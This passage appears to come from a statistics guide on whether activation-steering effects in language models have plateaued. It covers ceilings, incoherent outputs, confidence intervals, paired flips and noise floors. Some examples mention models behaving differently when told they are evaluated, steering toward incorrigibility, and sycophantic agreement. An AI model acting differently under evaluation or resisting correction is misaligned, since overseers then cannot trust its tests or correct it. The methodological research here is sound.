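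A few dozen extra exam questions would not have helped. The rise on HarmBench is about 2.6 in log-odds, and the same rise would take 99.7% to about 99.98%. A test of 40 questions would usually give 40 out of 40 at either rate. Even across all 13,937 questions in MMLU, the number of answers without the sign would drop only from about 42 to about 3.

BBH was flat for a different reason. Steering toward evaluation left the rate near 63%, even though a system prompt telling the model it was under evaluation raised it to 83.3%. BBH prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and the opening word almost perfectly predicts whether the sign appears. The 63% probably comes from a mixture of prompts that nearly always produce the sign and prompts that almost never do. Steering can't raise the rate much on the first group, and this vector apparently did little to the second. A rate of 70% in the invented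 sweep could come from the same kind of mixture.

When a measure starts near the bottom of its scale, it has little room to fall, so a flat curve can make steering look more precise than it is. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, steered Llama-3-8B-Instruct away from agreeing with its users. Without steering, the model agreed with false claims, such as that the Earth is flat, less than 6% of the time, and steering did not change this. However, steering reduced agreement with the opposite, true claims by 20%. A test of false claims alone would have missed this drop and suggested that the vector leaves factual judgement intact.

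A continuous readout can often detect an effect that a yes-or-no label hides. The usual choice is the difference between the logits of two answers, which are the scores the model gives them before it converts scores into probabilities. If the logit of "yes" exceeds that of "no" by D, and the model must choose one of them, the probability of "yes" is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−D)). Suppose each increase of 2 in steering strength adds 1 to D:

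| α | Logit difference D | Probability of "yes" | Most likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 98.2% | yes |
| 2 | 5 | 99.3% | yes |
| 4 | 6 | 99.8% | yes |
| 6 | 7 | 99.9% | yes |

The label never changes in this example, and the probability rises by less than two points. But the logit difference increases steadily, so the effect has not saturated.

Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, used the average logit difference over 200 test questions as their standard measure. They also counted how often the model chose the target answer, which gave mostly similar but noisier results. Steering toward corrigibility, a model's willingness to let people correct it, changed their models relatively little, which they attribute to the models already being highly corrigible without steering. When they reversed the corrigibility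 data set to steer toward incorrigibility, they got a strong effect.

Reversing the target is a simple remedy when a measure has reached its maximum. But Anderson and colleagues' standard measure, the logit difference, has no upper limit, so if they used it here, a maximum cannot fully explain the result. A model that already strongly favours an answer may also respond less to a further push, and the readout alone cannot establish why the response is small.

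If the answer that shows the behaviour is always option A, a vector can also raise the logit difference merely by favouring the letter A. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) checks for this by holding the vector fixed while reassigning the letters to different answers, and by replacing the letters with words or arbitrary codes. It compares raw differences only within one answer format, because each format has its own scale. Even a genuine shift between two options may not appear in free text, as Raj found with refusal.

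Graded scores need a different method. *The As-If Machine* (2026), a survey study of attitudes to policy risks, checks for ceilings with a Tobit model, which treats answers at either end of the scale as limits on an unseen score and estimates the effect on that score. The check found no sign that a ceiling had hidden the study's effects. An experimenter could apply the same model to flattery scores from 0 to 4, but it assumes that the unseen scores follow a bell curve, and the data would give it little information if nearly every response scored 4.

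When the unsteered score is already high, reporting gains as percentages makes the effect of steering look even smaller. On data where unsteered scores were 60 to 68 out of 100, Xenos and colleagues found improvements of 1% to 37%, compared with several hundred percent on their emotion data. A score of 60 can rise by at most 67%, and a score of 68 by at most 47%. Any claim that steering had little effect should include the unsteered score and the limits of the scale.

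### Responses too broken to grade

Strong steering can damage the text so much that a grader cannot sensibly judge some responses, and the experimenter has to decide how to handle them. In the sycophancy study, Buchan tested eight strengths from 0 to 4. The share of valid responses stayed above 88% up to α = 2 and fell below 68% at α = 4. Buchan treated 2 as the limit of coherent generation and based the conclusions on strengths up to that point. Over that range, agreement on sycophantic topics fell from 93% to 9%. Response length did not systematically decline, which supports the view that steering changed the model's behaviour rather than making the text collapse.

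Many experimenters would simply drop the invalid responses and calculate the rate from the rest. But the remaining responses may come from a different set of items at each strength. Suppose the invented sweep continues to α = 12, where ten of the 40 responses are meaningless fragments. Of the 30 valid responses, 21 show the behaviour. The rate is 70%, exactly as it was at α = 8, but its meaning depends on which items dropped out:

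| The ten lost items, as graded at α = 8 | The other 30 items at α = 8 | The same 30 items at α = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| All showed the behaviour | 18 of 30 (60%) | 21 of 30 (70%) |
| None showed the behaviour | 28 of 30 (93%) | 21 of 30 (70%) |

The same flat line can therefore hide a rise of 10 points or a fall of 23. Adding more prompts would not fix this, because steering would still remove the same kinds of item.

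The lost responses are unlikely to be a random selection. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) scored individual responses from two steered Llama models for coherence and accuracy, and found that the two scores correlated at about 0.30 in each model. Accuracy was 30% to 35% among responses with the lowest coherence scores and 70% to 90% among those with the highest. Dropping the incoherent responses would have removed mostly wrong answers and so raised the measured accuracy.

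Another approach is to keep every prompt in the denominator and count an incoherent response as not showing the behaviour. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to measure how often steering makes a model give harmful answers. It divides the number of responses that are harmful and score above 50 for coherence by the number of prompts evaluated. This rate rose at lower steering strengths and fell at higher ones as the output degenerated. A low rate can therefore mean either that steering was too weak or that it was strong enough to make the text incoherent.

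Counting this way keeps the items the same but can produce a false plateau. For example, 28 of 40 responses might show the behaviour at α = 8, while at α = 10 five are incoherent and 28 of the other 35 show it. The count has not changed, but the rate among coherent responses has risen from 70% to 80%. Stronger steering increased the behaviour but also damaged the text, and the two effects cancelled out in the count.

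For this reason, experimenters should report three counts at each strength: responses that show the behaviour, valid responses that do not, and invalid responses. Readers can then calculate the rate with or without the invalid responses, and the range of rates possible if every response had been gradable. At α = 12 in the example, that range is 21 to 31 items, or 52.5% to 77.5%, which is too wide to support a plateau. Experimenters can also compare strengths using only the items that gave valid responses at every strength. This keeps the comparison fair but limits the conclusion to prompts that still give valid responses under strong steering.

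Researchers test coherence in several ways. bamdad combined a measure of repetition with a measure of how improbable the text is under the unsteered model, and rejected the largest apparent formality effect on Mistral because it came from repetitive, degenerate output. Donnelly and colleagues kept only the steering settings that lowered StrategyQA accuracy by at most 5 points. Both tests can miss a fluent response that ignores its prompt. To catch such responses, Xenos and colleagues scored fluency and adherence to the prompt separately and used the lower score. They also repeated their comparisons at several cut-offs, because a result that depends on one cut-off may come from the filter.

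Experimenters can also use these measurements to set the highest steering strength they analyse. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* sets such a limit from its own data and treats readings above it as unreliable. An experimenter who sets the limit before looking at the behaviour rates cannot choose, even unintentionally, the range where the curve looks flat.

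## How much change a small sample can rule out

On a plateau, the true behaviour rates at different steering strengths differ by less than the margin δ. We can't know these rates exactly from forty prompts, but a confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for each.

If an evaluator drew many separate samples and calculated a 95% interval from each, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true rate. The share that actually contain it is called the method's coverage. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, warn that the 95% describes the method over many uses, and only if its assumptions hold. It is not the probability that one particular interval contains the true rate. Nor is it the chance that a second study of the same size will give an estimate inside the first study's interval, which is only 83% under ideal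 conditions. A repeat of the sweep could therefore give a noticeably different count at α = 2 even if the true rate had not changed.

### Four intervals for a single rate

Let n be the number of items, k the number that show the behaviour, and p̂ = k/n the measured rate. The simplest interval is the normal approximation, or Wald interval:

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂) ÷ n)

The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between a measured rate and the true one. The factor of 1.96 comes from the bell curve, which has 95% of its area within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre. For 28 of 40 items, the standard error is 7.2 percentage points and the interval runs from 56% to 84%.

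This method calculates the standard error from the measured rate, which may itself be well off. The Wilson interval instead considers every possible true rate p, works out the standard error that p would produce, and keeps p if the measured rate lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. Solving the resulting quadratic equation gives

[k + z²/2 ± z√(np̂(1 − p̂) + z²/4)] ÷ (n + z²), with z = 1.96

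The centre of the interval is the rate you would get by adding about four items to the sample, two with the behaviour and two without, because z² is close to 4 (Anglin, 2026, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*). The extra items pull the interval toward 50%, most strongly when n is small.

The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. For a count of k out of n, its lower limit is the true rate at which a count of k or more would have a 2.5% chance, and its upper limit is the rate at which a count of k or fewer would have a 2.5% chance. These limits are the 2.5% point of the Beta(k, n − k + 1) distribution and the 97.5% point of the Beta(k + 1, n − k) distribution. The interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, and usually more often, so it is wider than it needs to be.

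A Bayesian interval starts from an assumption about which rates were plausible before the experiment. If every rate from 0 to 100% was equally plausible, the data turn this into the distribution Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k), whose middle 95% is the interval. Given the starting assumption, this interval has a 95% probability of containing the true rate. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends either this method or Wilson's for a single rate.

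| Method | 28 of 40 items | 40 of 40 items |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 56% to 84% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 55% to 82% | 91% to 100% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 53% to 83% | 91% to 100% |
| Bayesian | 54% to 82% | 91% to 99.9% |

At 28 of 40, the methods disagree by only two or three points at either end of the interval, so choosing a different formula doesn't make 40 items much more informative.

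### What the flat counts allow

The Wilson intervals for the invented sweep are:

| Steering strength α | Items showing the behaviour (of 40) | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 22% to 50% |
| 2 | 27 | 52% to 80% |
| 4 | 28 | 55% to 82% |
| 6 | 27 | 52% to 80% |
| 8 | 28 | 55% to 82% |

The unsteered interval ends just below where the others begin, so the underlying rate almost certainly changed at the first step.

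The flat stretch is much less certain, because each of its four intervals is about 28 points wide. If the true rate climbed steadily through 60%, 67%, 73% and 80%, each rate would lie inside the interval for its strength. The expected counts would be 24, 26.7, 29.3 and 32, and the observed counts were 27, 28, 27 and 28. If each strength had its own set of prompts, counts sampled from this climb would differ from the expected counts by at least this much about a third of the time. A flat rate near 69% fits better, but not by enough to reject the climb. A fall from 77% to 60% is also compatible with all four intervals.

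### The difference between two strengths

The almost complete overlap between the intervals at α = 2 and α = 8 doesn't establish that the two rates are equal. Intervals can overlap even when the data show a difference. Suppose 20 of 40 items show the behaviour at one strength and 29 of 40 at another. The Wilson intervals overlap, running from 35% to 65% and from 57% to 84%. Yet if the two samples are independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 2 to 43 points, which excludes zero.

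Two separate intervals can overlap even when the difference between the rates is statistically significant. They overlap until the gap between the observed rates exceeds the sum of their half-widths. If the true rates were equal despite such a gap, one sample would have to be far too low and the other far too high, which is less likely than either error alone. Independent errors of sizes a and b combine to √(a² + b²), which is less than a + b. If the half-widths are equal, the difference has a half-width only 1.41 times as large, but the separate intervals overlap until the gap reaches twice one interval's half-width. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) lists judging overlapping error bars by eye among common practices that do not answer the question.

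The evaluator should calculate an interval for the difference itself. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for independent samples:

(p̂₂ − p̂₁) ± 1.96 × √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

Here SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two rates. Between α = 2 and α = 8, the measured rate rises by 2.5 points. The standard errors are 7.4 and 7.2 points, which combine to 10.4, so the interval is 2.5 points plus or minus about 20. The sweep is therefore compatible with any change from a fall of 18 points to a rise of 23.

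For small samples, Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian version. It draws many values from each rate's Beta distribution, subtracts them in pairs and takes the middle 95% of the differences. Here it gives nearly the same interval, about −17 to +22 points. It also gives a 59% probability, only slightly better than even, that the rate is higher at α = 8.

The evidence for the first step is much better. Between α = 0 and α = 2, the rate rises by 32.5 points, and the same method gives an interval from 12 to 53. Even the lower end exceeds a margin of 10 points. The sweep can therefore show that steering changed the behaviour, but not that the change stopped at α = 2.

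Both calculations treat the answers at different strengths as independent, although the experimenter used the same 40 prompts throughout. Comparing each prompt with itself can narrow the interval, sometimes considerably. Without that gain, the sample size sets the precision:

| Items at each strength | Uncertainty in one rate near 70% | Uncertainty in the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | ±14 points | ±20 points |
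| 100 | ±9 points | ±13 points |
| 250 | ±6 points | ±8 points |
| 400 | ±4 points | ±6 points |
| 1,000 | ±3 points | ±4 points |

Halving the uncertainty takes four times as many items. An evaluator would need about 160 items per strength to reach ±10 points for the difference, and about 650 to reach ±5. These are the minimum numbers for claiming a plateau within the same margins, because with that few items the whole interval fits inside the margin only if the measured difference is almost exactly zero.

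A claim about the whole range from 2 to 8 needs still more data, because it involves every pair of strengths. *Scoring What Matters* (2026), a paper on comparing language models, points out that several 95% intervals do not necessarily have 95% joint coverage. If four intervals are independent, the chance that all four contain their true rates is 0.95⁴, or 81%. For small evaluations, Arawjo recommends the Šidák correction, which raises each interval's confidence level so that their joint coverage is 95%. The four nonzero strengths form six pairs, so each pair needs a 99.1% interval, and the uncertainty in each difference grows from ±20 points to about ±27.

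### When every item has the same label

If all 40 items show the behaviour, then p̂(1 − p̂) = 0, and the normal approximation gives an interval of zero width at exactly 100%. Taken literally, this would mean that 40 prompts are enough to prove the behaviour universal. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) says the result "does not make sense" for a finite sample. The Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals both extend down to about 91%.

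If the true rate is p, the chance that all 40 items show the behaviour is p⁴⁰. At a true rate of 95%, this is about 13%, so a perfect score would not be unusual. At 91.2%, the Clopper–Pearson limit, the chance drops to 2.5%.

The rule of three is a quick way to estimate this limit: if none of n items shows the behaviour, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The rule comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so p is about 3/n. With 40 items, the upper limit is 7.5% if none shows the behaviour, and the lower limit is 92.5% if all do. These limits are slightly tighter than the Wilson limits because the rule puts all of the 5% risk of error on one side, while a two-sided interval puts 2.5% on each. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to medical reviews, recommends the rule for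 samples of more than 30 and warns that seeing no cases of harm does not prove a treatment harmless.

A sweep can score 40 out of 40 at several strengths in a row even if the true rate differs between them by several percentage points. For example, the true rate could be 99% at one strength and 93% at another. At 93%, the chance of a perfect score is still about 5%.

The bootstrap, another popular method, fails in the same way. It draws thousands of new samples of 40 from the original 40 labels, with replacement, calculates the rate in each, and takes the middle 95% of these rates. If every original label is a yes, every resampled label is too, so the interval again has zero width. *Scoring What Matters* describes the same problem for differences, where a bootstrap interval can run from 0 to 0 when all the observed differences are zero. An experimenter whose 40 items kept their labels between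 two strengths would therefore get an interval that seems to prove a perfect plateau, even though, by the rule of three, up to 7.5% of similar items could still change.

### How often the intervals are right

Bowyer and colleagues tested these methods on simulated evaluations, where they knew the true rate. They drew 100 true rates at random between 0 and 1. For each, they generated 200 data sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), or 80,000 in all. They calculated intervals for every data set at confidence levels from 80% to 99.5% and counted how many contained the true rate. They repeated the experiment five times with different random seeds.

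Even with 100 items, nominal 95% intervals from the normal approximation covered the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and coverage was worse in smaller samples. Bootstrap intervals also covered the true rate too rarely, even with 10,000 resamples per data set. Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to their stated coverage at every sample size, while Clopper–Pearson intervals were too wide. Bowyer and colleagues found that the normal approximation failed in similar ways when they compared two models, whether on separate questions or on the same ones. They recommend Bayesian intervals for these comparisons.

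The main simulation favours the Bayesian method because it draws the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes. When Bowyer and colleagues drew the rates from other distributions, Bayesian coverage got worse in some cases but generally stayed at least as good as that of the normal approximation.

Arawjo's simulations lead to the same advice for single rates. They use 12 true rates between 2% and 98%, with many near the extremes, where the methods differ most. The average coverage of nominal 95% intervals was:

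| Method | 15 items | 30 items | 50 items | 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 69% | 80% | 88% | 91% |
| Bootstrap | 69% | 80% | 88% | 91% |
| Wilson | 96% | 96% | 95% | 95% |

Arawjo also drew small samples from real benchmark results. Average coverage was 91% for both the normal approximation and the bootstrap, and 96% for Wilson intervals. Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items.

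Most of the failures at extreme rates come from samples in which every item has the same label. With a true rate of 95% and ten items, Anglin found that the normal-approximation interval contained the true rate only 40% of the time. All ten items show the behaviour in 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, of samples, and in each of those the interval shrinks to the single point 100% and misses the true rate.

The choice of formula matters much less for the invented sweep. At a true rate of 70% with 40 items, exact binomial probabilities give coverage of 93.0% for the normal approximation and 94.4% for Wilson. Using the normal approximation here would be a minor mistake compared with treating the four counts as exact.

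For evaluations with many questions, Miller recommends standard errors based on the central limit theorem. Under that theorem, averages of many independent scores closely follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, whatever the distribution of the individual scores. Miller therefore considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the estimate is complicated. With 700 yes labels out of 1,000, the normal approximation and Wilson intervals differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point at each end.

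Bowyer and colleagues agree that the normal approximation works well for thousands of questions. They decline to name a sample size at which it becomes safe, because this depends on the context, and argue that the alternatives are just as easy to use and no worse for large samples. A fixed threshold would fail partly because the sample size needed depends on how often the behaviour occurs. If a behaviour appears in one response in 1,000, a test of 1,000 items has a 37% chance of finding no cases, and the normal approximation would then give an interval of zero width. An evaluator needs a good number of both yes and no labels, which a large sample does not guarantee.

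All these intervals assume the grader's labels are correct. Suppose a grader recognises 85% of the responses that show the behaviour and wrongly marks 15% of the others as showing it. A true climb of 20 points would then appear as a climb of 14, however many items the evaluator used, so a grader's random mistakes can make a curve look flatter than it is. Arawjo recommends having people label a random subset of responses to estimate the grader's bias, then correcting the interval for it. Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human labels and 50 graded items for this correction, so the invented sweep would be too small.

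### Several items from one template

The formulas also assume that the items are independent. Evaluators often break this assumption by writing a few templates and filling each with different names or topics. Suppose the 40 prompts come from eight templates with five variants each, so that each template's variants form what statisticians call a cluster. If one template asks for feedback on a poem and another for feedback on a business plan, the model may flatter the user on all five poem prompts and none of the business prompts. The other four poem prompts then add little information beyond the first.

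The loss of information depends on ρ, the intra-class correlation, which is the share of the variation in labels that lies between clusters. It is 0 if variants of one template are no more alike than any other prompts, and 1 if they always get the same label. Anglin gives the standard approximation for clusters of B items:

effective sample size = n ÷ [1 + ρ(B − 1)]

The quantity in brackets is the design effect. With five variants per template and ρ = 0.25, it is 2, so the 40 prompts give only as much information as 20 independent ones. The Wilson interval for a rate of 70% widens from 55–82% to 48–85%. Anglin also adjusts for the number of clusters, because eight templates give only a rough idea of how much templates differ. This reduces the effective sample size to about 14 and widens the interval to 44–87%.

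In one of Anglin's simulations, between 5 and 50 people each wrote about 30 texts, the true rate was 90%, and ρ was only about 0.11. A nominal 95% Agresti–Coull interval that didn't account for the clusters covered the true rate about 65% of the time, although this type of interval, a close relative of Wilson's, performs well on independent items. Intervals adjusted for both the clusters and their number had approximately the right coverage.

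Miller measured how much clustering increases the standard error in real evaluations of Anthropic models. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the standard error that allowed for clusters was 3.05 times the naive one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which translates each mathematics problem into several languages, and only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. Miller recommends reporting the number of clusters alongside the number of questions. But the standard correction that Miller uses needs plenty of data. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, it still gave poor coverage with few questions, and only a Bayesian model that included the clusters was accurate at every sample size.

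Clusters can also make a flat line harder to interpret. If stronger steering affects all the variants of a template together, the count moves in jumps of up to five, and a sweep may stay flat because the steering hasn't yet reached the strength at which any of the eight templates responds. Testing eight new templates with one prompt each could reveal more about this than testing another 40 variants of the old ones.

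Repeated responses to one prompt form a cluster too. At each strength, Taimeskhanov and colleagues collected 32 responses to each of 12 prompts, or 384 in total. If ρ were 0.3, the design effect would be 10.3, and those 384 responses would give about as much evidence about prompts in general as 37 independent ones. Collecting more responses to the same 12 prompts could not raise that number above 40 (12 ÷ 0.3).

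## Whether the same prompts respond at every strength

The interval of ±20 points for the change from α = 2 to α = 8 ignored the fact that both sets of labels came from the same 40 prompts. The totals of 27 and 28 don't reveal whether the same prompts showed the behaviour at both strengths, and two very different sets of labels would give those totals:

| Label at α = 2 | Label at α = 8 | Version A | Version B |
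|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 27 items | 19 items |
| yes | no | 0 | 8 |
| no | yes | 1 | 9 |
| no | no | 12 | 4 |

An item flips when its label differs between two strengths, or between two runs at one strength. One item flips in version A, while 17 flip in version B, nine gaining the behaviour and eight losing it. If the labels at the two strengths were independent, about 18.9 items (67.5% of 70% of 40) would be expected to have a yes at both, close to the 19 in version B. With these two totals, the number of flips could be any odd number from 1 to 25.

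The difference is larger across the whole flat stretch, where the counts were 27, 28, 27 and 28. One item switching back and forth could account for every change, in which case the other 39 would keep the same label at all four strengths. If the labels were independent from one strength to the next, only about nine items would be expected to do so.

### What pairing does to the uncertainty

To calculate the uncertainty from the item labels, score each item +1 if it gains the behaviour between the two strengths, −1 if it loses it and 0 if its label stays the same. Let b be the number of items that gain it and c the number that lose it. The average score is (b − c)/n, which is the change in the behaviour rate, and the average squared score is (b + c)/n. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average. Dividing it by n and taking the square root gives the standard error of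 the change:

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) ÷ n

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) derives the same variance and shows that it matches the bootstrap result. For version A the standard error is √(1 − 1/40) ÷ 40, or 2.5 percentage points. For version B it is √(17 − 1/40) ÷ 40, or 10.3 points.

The measured rise is 2.5 points in both versions. The 95% interval runs from about −2 to +7 points in version A and from about −18 to +23 in version B, which is no narrower than the interval that ignored the pairing. As Miller explains, pairing reduces the variance only to the extent that the two sets of scores rise and fall together across items, and in version B they hardly do.

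The interval for version A is somewhat too narrow because a bell curve is a poor approximation when only one prompt flips. One flip in 40 is compatible with up to 13% of similar prompts flipping, according to the Clopper–Pearson method.

The number of flips largely determines how many items an experimenter needs. If gains and losses roughly balance, the uncertainty is:

| Share of items that flip | Uncertainty in the change, 40 items | Items needed for ±5 points |
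|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (version A) | ±5 points | about 40 |
| 10% | ±10 points | about 150 |
| 20% | ±14 points | about 310 |
| 42.5% (version B) | ±20 points | about 650 |

Wang's rule of thumb, based on comparisons of many pairs of models, is that the paired variance on most benchmarks is close to p(1 − p), where p is the model's accuracy. At 70% accuracy, that means about eight flips in 40 items. Two strengths of one steered model might agree more closely than two different models do, but the experimenter has to count the flips to know.

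### Equal totals in real evaluations

The best records of changed answers that cancel out in overall accuracy come from research on quantization, which compresses a model by storing its weights in fewer bits. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) introduced the term "flips" for answers that change between the original and the compressed model. It found that accuracy usually differed by no more than 2%, although 5% or more of the answers could change.

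Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 such comparisons from public records. The two models had exactly the same accuracy in 145 of them, but got different questions right in 128 of those. The median share of changed items across the 145 was 7.2%. In the most extreme case, 34 of 198 questions went from right to wrong and another 34 from wrong to right. Singh cautions that exact ties are more likely to occur by chance in a small test, and that the most extreme case came from an older and noisier set of compressed models.

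Ties of this kind also occur in larger tests. In *The Vulnerability Window* (2026), compressing Qwen2.5-7B changed 6.37% of its judgements about which of two responses was better. Of these changes, 94 went one way and 96 the other, so accuracy changed by only 0.07 points.

### The noise floor

The 17 flips in version B have two possible explanations. The model may have had roughly a 69% chance of showing the behaviour on each prompt at both strengths, in which case the labels changed by luck. Or the extra strength may have switched the behaviour on for some prompts and off for others. An experimenter can distinguish these by running one strength twice and comparing the 17 flips with the number between those two runs, which is the noise floor.

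For one item, let p be the chance of a yes at α = 2 and q the chance at α = 8. Two runs at α = 2 disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs at α = 8 with probability 2q(1 − q). One run at each strength disagrees with probability

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first two terms on the right add up to the average of the two rerun probabilities. The expected excess over the noise floor is therefore (p − q)², the squared change in the item's chance, summed over the items. The two strengths may have different noise floors, so the experimenter should rerun both if possible.

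If reruns at both strengths also produce about 17 flips, the flips in Version B could all be prediction noise, which occurs when a model answers the same item differently on different runs. If the reruns produce only three flips, about 14 of the 17 reflect real changes, roughly seven in each direction. The average rate could still meet the definition of a plateau, but the effect would not have saturated, because α = 8 would produce the behaviour on a different set of prompts from α = 2.

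A flip count that matches the floor doesn't rule out a slow climb. If every prompt's chance rose by 9 points, as in the earlier climb from 65% to 74%, the expected excess would be 0.09² × 40, or about a third of one flip. Counting flips can reveal large changes in individual prompts that cancel in the average, but a small change shared by all the prompts has to be detected in the average.

A high floor is also a reason to read the responses. On the useless plateau at very large strengths, the output no longer depends on the prompt, so sampled responses would produce the same pattern as version B, with as many flips between reruns as between strengths.

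Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, show how much a floor can vary. They studied two models that choose one option from a fixed list, and ran both on the same 2,400 questions. Before judging what quantization had done, they counted the flips from changes that should not have mattered:

| What changed | Flips, 9-billion-parameter model | Flips, 27-billion-parameter model |
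|---|---|---|
| Restart with identical settings | 0 to 20 | 0 to 22 |
| Different serving software | 6 to 8 | 13 to 16 |
| Number of questions processed together | 8 | 15 |
| Different code for some of the layers | 10 | 14 |
| 8-bit quantization | 21 to 51 | 25 to 39 |
| 4-bit quantization | 139 | 84 to 136 |

They then reported how far each quantization effect exceeded these counts. Every 4-bit effect was clearly larger than the effects of all the other sources. One 8-bit version of the smaller model flipped 21 decisions, which they could not distinguish from the 20 flips caused by restarting a 4-bit version.

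The floor varied between runs. Three separate starts of the same 4-bit version of the larger model differed from one another by 4 to 22 flips, depending on the pair, so a single rerun can make the floor look lower than it is. Accuracy alone would have hidden most of the quantization effect. On the full set of 31,275 questions, one 4-bit version got 436 decisions wrong that the original got right, but the net change in correct decisions was only six.

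Even 22 flips in 2,400 decisions would be less than half an item in 40. The floor may be much higher in a steering experiment with sampled free text, where one different word early on can change the rest of the response.

The experimenter should calculate the floor from item labels rather than from the spread of the totals. Wang simulated 100 questions answered five times each and estimated the prediction noise both ways. The estimate from the five totals had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from the individual questions. With 40 prompts, two runs could easily both total 27 by chance even if the labels had a lot of prediction noise.

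### Data noise and prediction noise

Wang separates the total noise in an evaluation into two parts. Data noise comes from having drawn these items and not others, and it depends on how much the items differ in their chance of a yes. Prediction noise comes from the randomness of each response. If the experimenter collects K responses to each of n items,

variance of the measured rate = data variance ÷ n + prediction variance ÷ (nK)

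Here the data variance is the variance across items of p, an item's chance of getting a yes, and the prediction variance is the average of p(1 − p) over the items. Adding items reduces both terms, but adding responses per item reduces only the second.

Miller works through a case in which the items' chances are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. The data variance is 1/12 and the prediction variance is 1/6. Collecting two responses per item instead of one cuts the total variance by a third, four responses cut it by half, and no number of responses can cut it by more than two-thirds. With 40 items, the standard error would fall from 7.9 points to 6.5 with two responses and 5.6 with four, but never below 4.6. Miller advises adding responses until the prediction variance divided by the number of responses per item is much smaller than the data variance.

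The same formula works for a change between two strengths. The data variance is then the variance of the items' true changes, and the prediction variance is the sum of those at the two strengths. How far repeats help version B depends on the source of its flips. This is the standard error of the change for 40 items:

| Responses per item at each strength | All flips are prediction noise | Half the variance is prediction noise | All flips are lasting changes in items |
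|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3 points | 10.3 points | 10.3 points |
| 4 | 5.2 points | 8.1 points | 10.3 points |
| 16 | 2.6 points | 7.5 points | 10.3 points |

If prediction noise caused all the flips, 16 responses per prompt would make the estimate from 40 prompts almost as precise as it is in version A. If the prompts really respond differently to stronger steering, the experimenter needs more prompts.

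A design with few prompts and many responses per prompt, such as the 12 prompts with 32 responses each that Taimeskhanov and colleagues used, can measure a change between two strengths much more precisely than the rate at either strength, if the prompts respond to the extra strength in much the same way. Twelve prompts are too few to check well whether they do.

Wang illustrates the gains with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for two models that each solve about half:

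| Method | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for significance at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Separate samples, one answer per problem | 6 points | 11 points |
| Separate samples, answers averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, answers averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Pairing and averaging each help a little on their own, but together they reduce the detectable difference to between a third and a fifth of its original size. Pairing removes most of the variation in difficulty between problems, and averaging removes most of the prediction noise that remains. In Wang's comparisons, the paired prediction noise was usually larger than the paired data noise, so averaging was worth the extra sampling. Those results come from tests with right and wrong answers. The balance between the two kinds of noise may differ for flattery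 or refusal under steering, so it needs to be measured there.

When K is small, a prompt can seem to respond differently at two strengths when it doesn't. Suppose a prompt has a 70% chance of a yes at both α = 2 and α = 8. With four responses at each strength, it could easily score three out of four at α = 2 and two out of four at α = 8. To estimate the data variance of the changes, the experimenter must therefore subtract the leftover prediction noise, which is the prediction variance divided by K. On the mathematics benchmark MATH500, with five answers per question, Wang found that omitting this correction put the estimate off by about 70%, however many questions the test had.

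Data noise matters only if the claim extends beyond the tested prompts. Evaluators who care only about a fixed list, such as a set of known jailbreaks, can ignore it, and enough repeated responses would show whether the rate on that list had changed. A claim that "the model's flattery levels off at α = 2" also covers untested prompts, so it has to account for both kinds of noise.

### What greedy decoding hides

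The floor can be slightly above zero even with greedy decoding, which should give the same text on every rerun. Computers round the results of additions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. In fast inference software, the order depends on how many requests are processed together (*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, 2026). When two tokens are nearly tied, this rounding difference can change which one the model outputs.

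*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that one prompt to Qwen3-8B produced the same greedy output alone, in batches of 32 and 128 copies, and among 128 mixed prompts, but in a batch of eight copies the output differed from the 58th token onward. Fixing the random seed doesn't always prevent such differences, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). An experimenter who runs α = 2 in one batch size and α = 8 in another could therefore see a few flips that steering didn't cause.

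A more serious problem is that greedy decoding replaces each prompt's chance of a "yes" with a single label. Suppose the model answers with one word, and at α = 2 it has a 55% chance of "yes" on 27 prompts and a 5% chance on the other 13. At α = 8, the chance on the 27 prompts has risen to 95%, while the other 13 are unchanged. Greedy decoding gives 27 out of 40 at both strengths, with no flips, but the expected rate under sampling rises from 39% to 66%. The item table looks even more stable than version A, even though the effect is still growing quickly.

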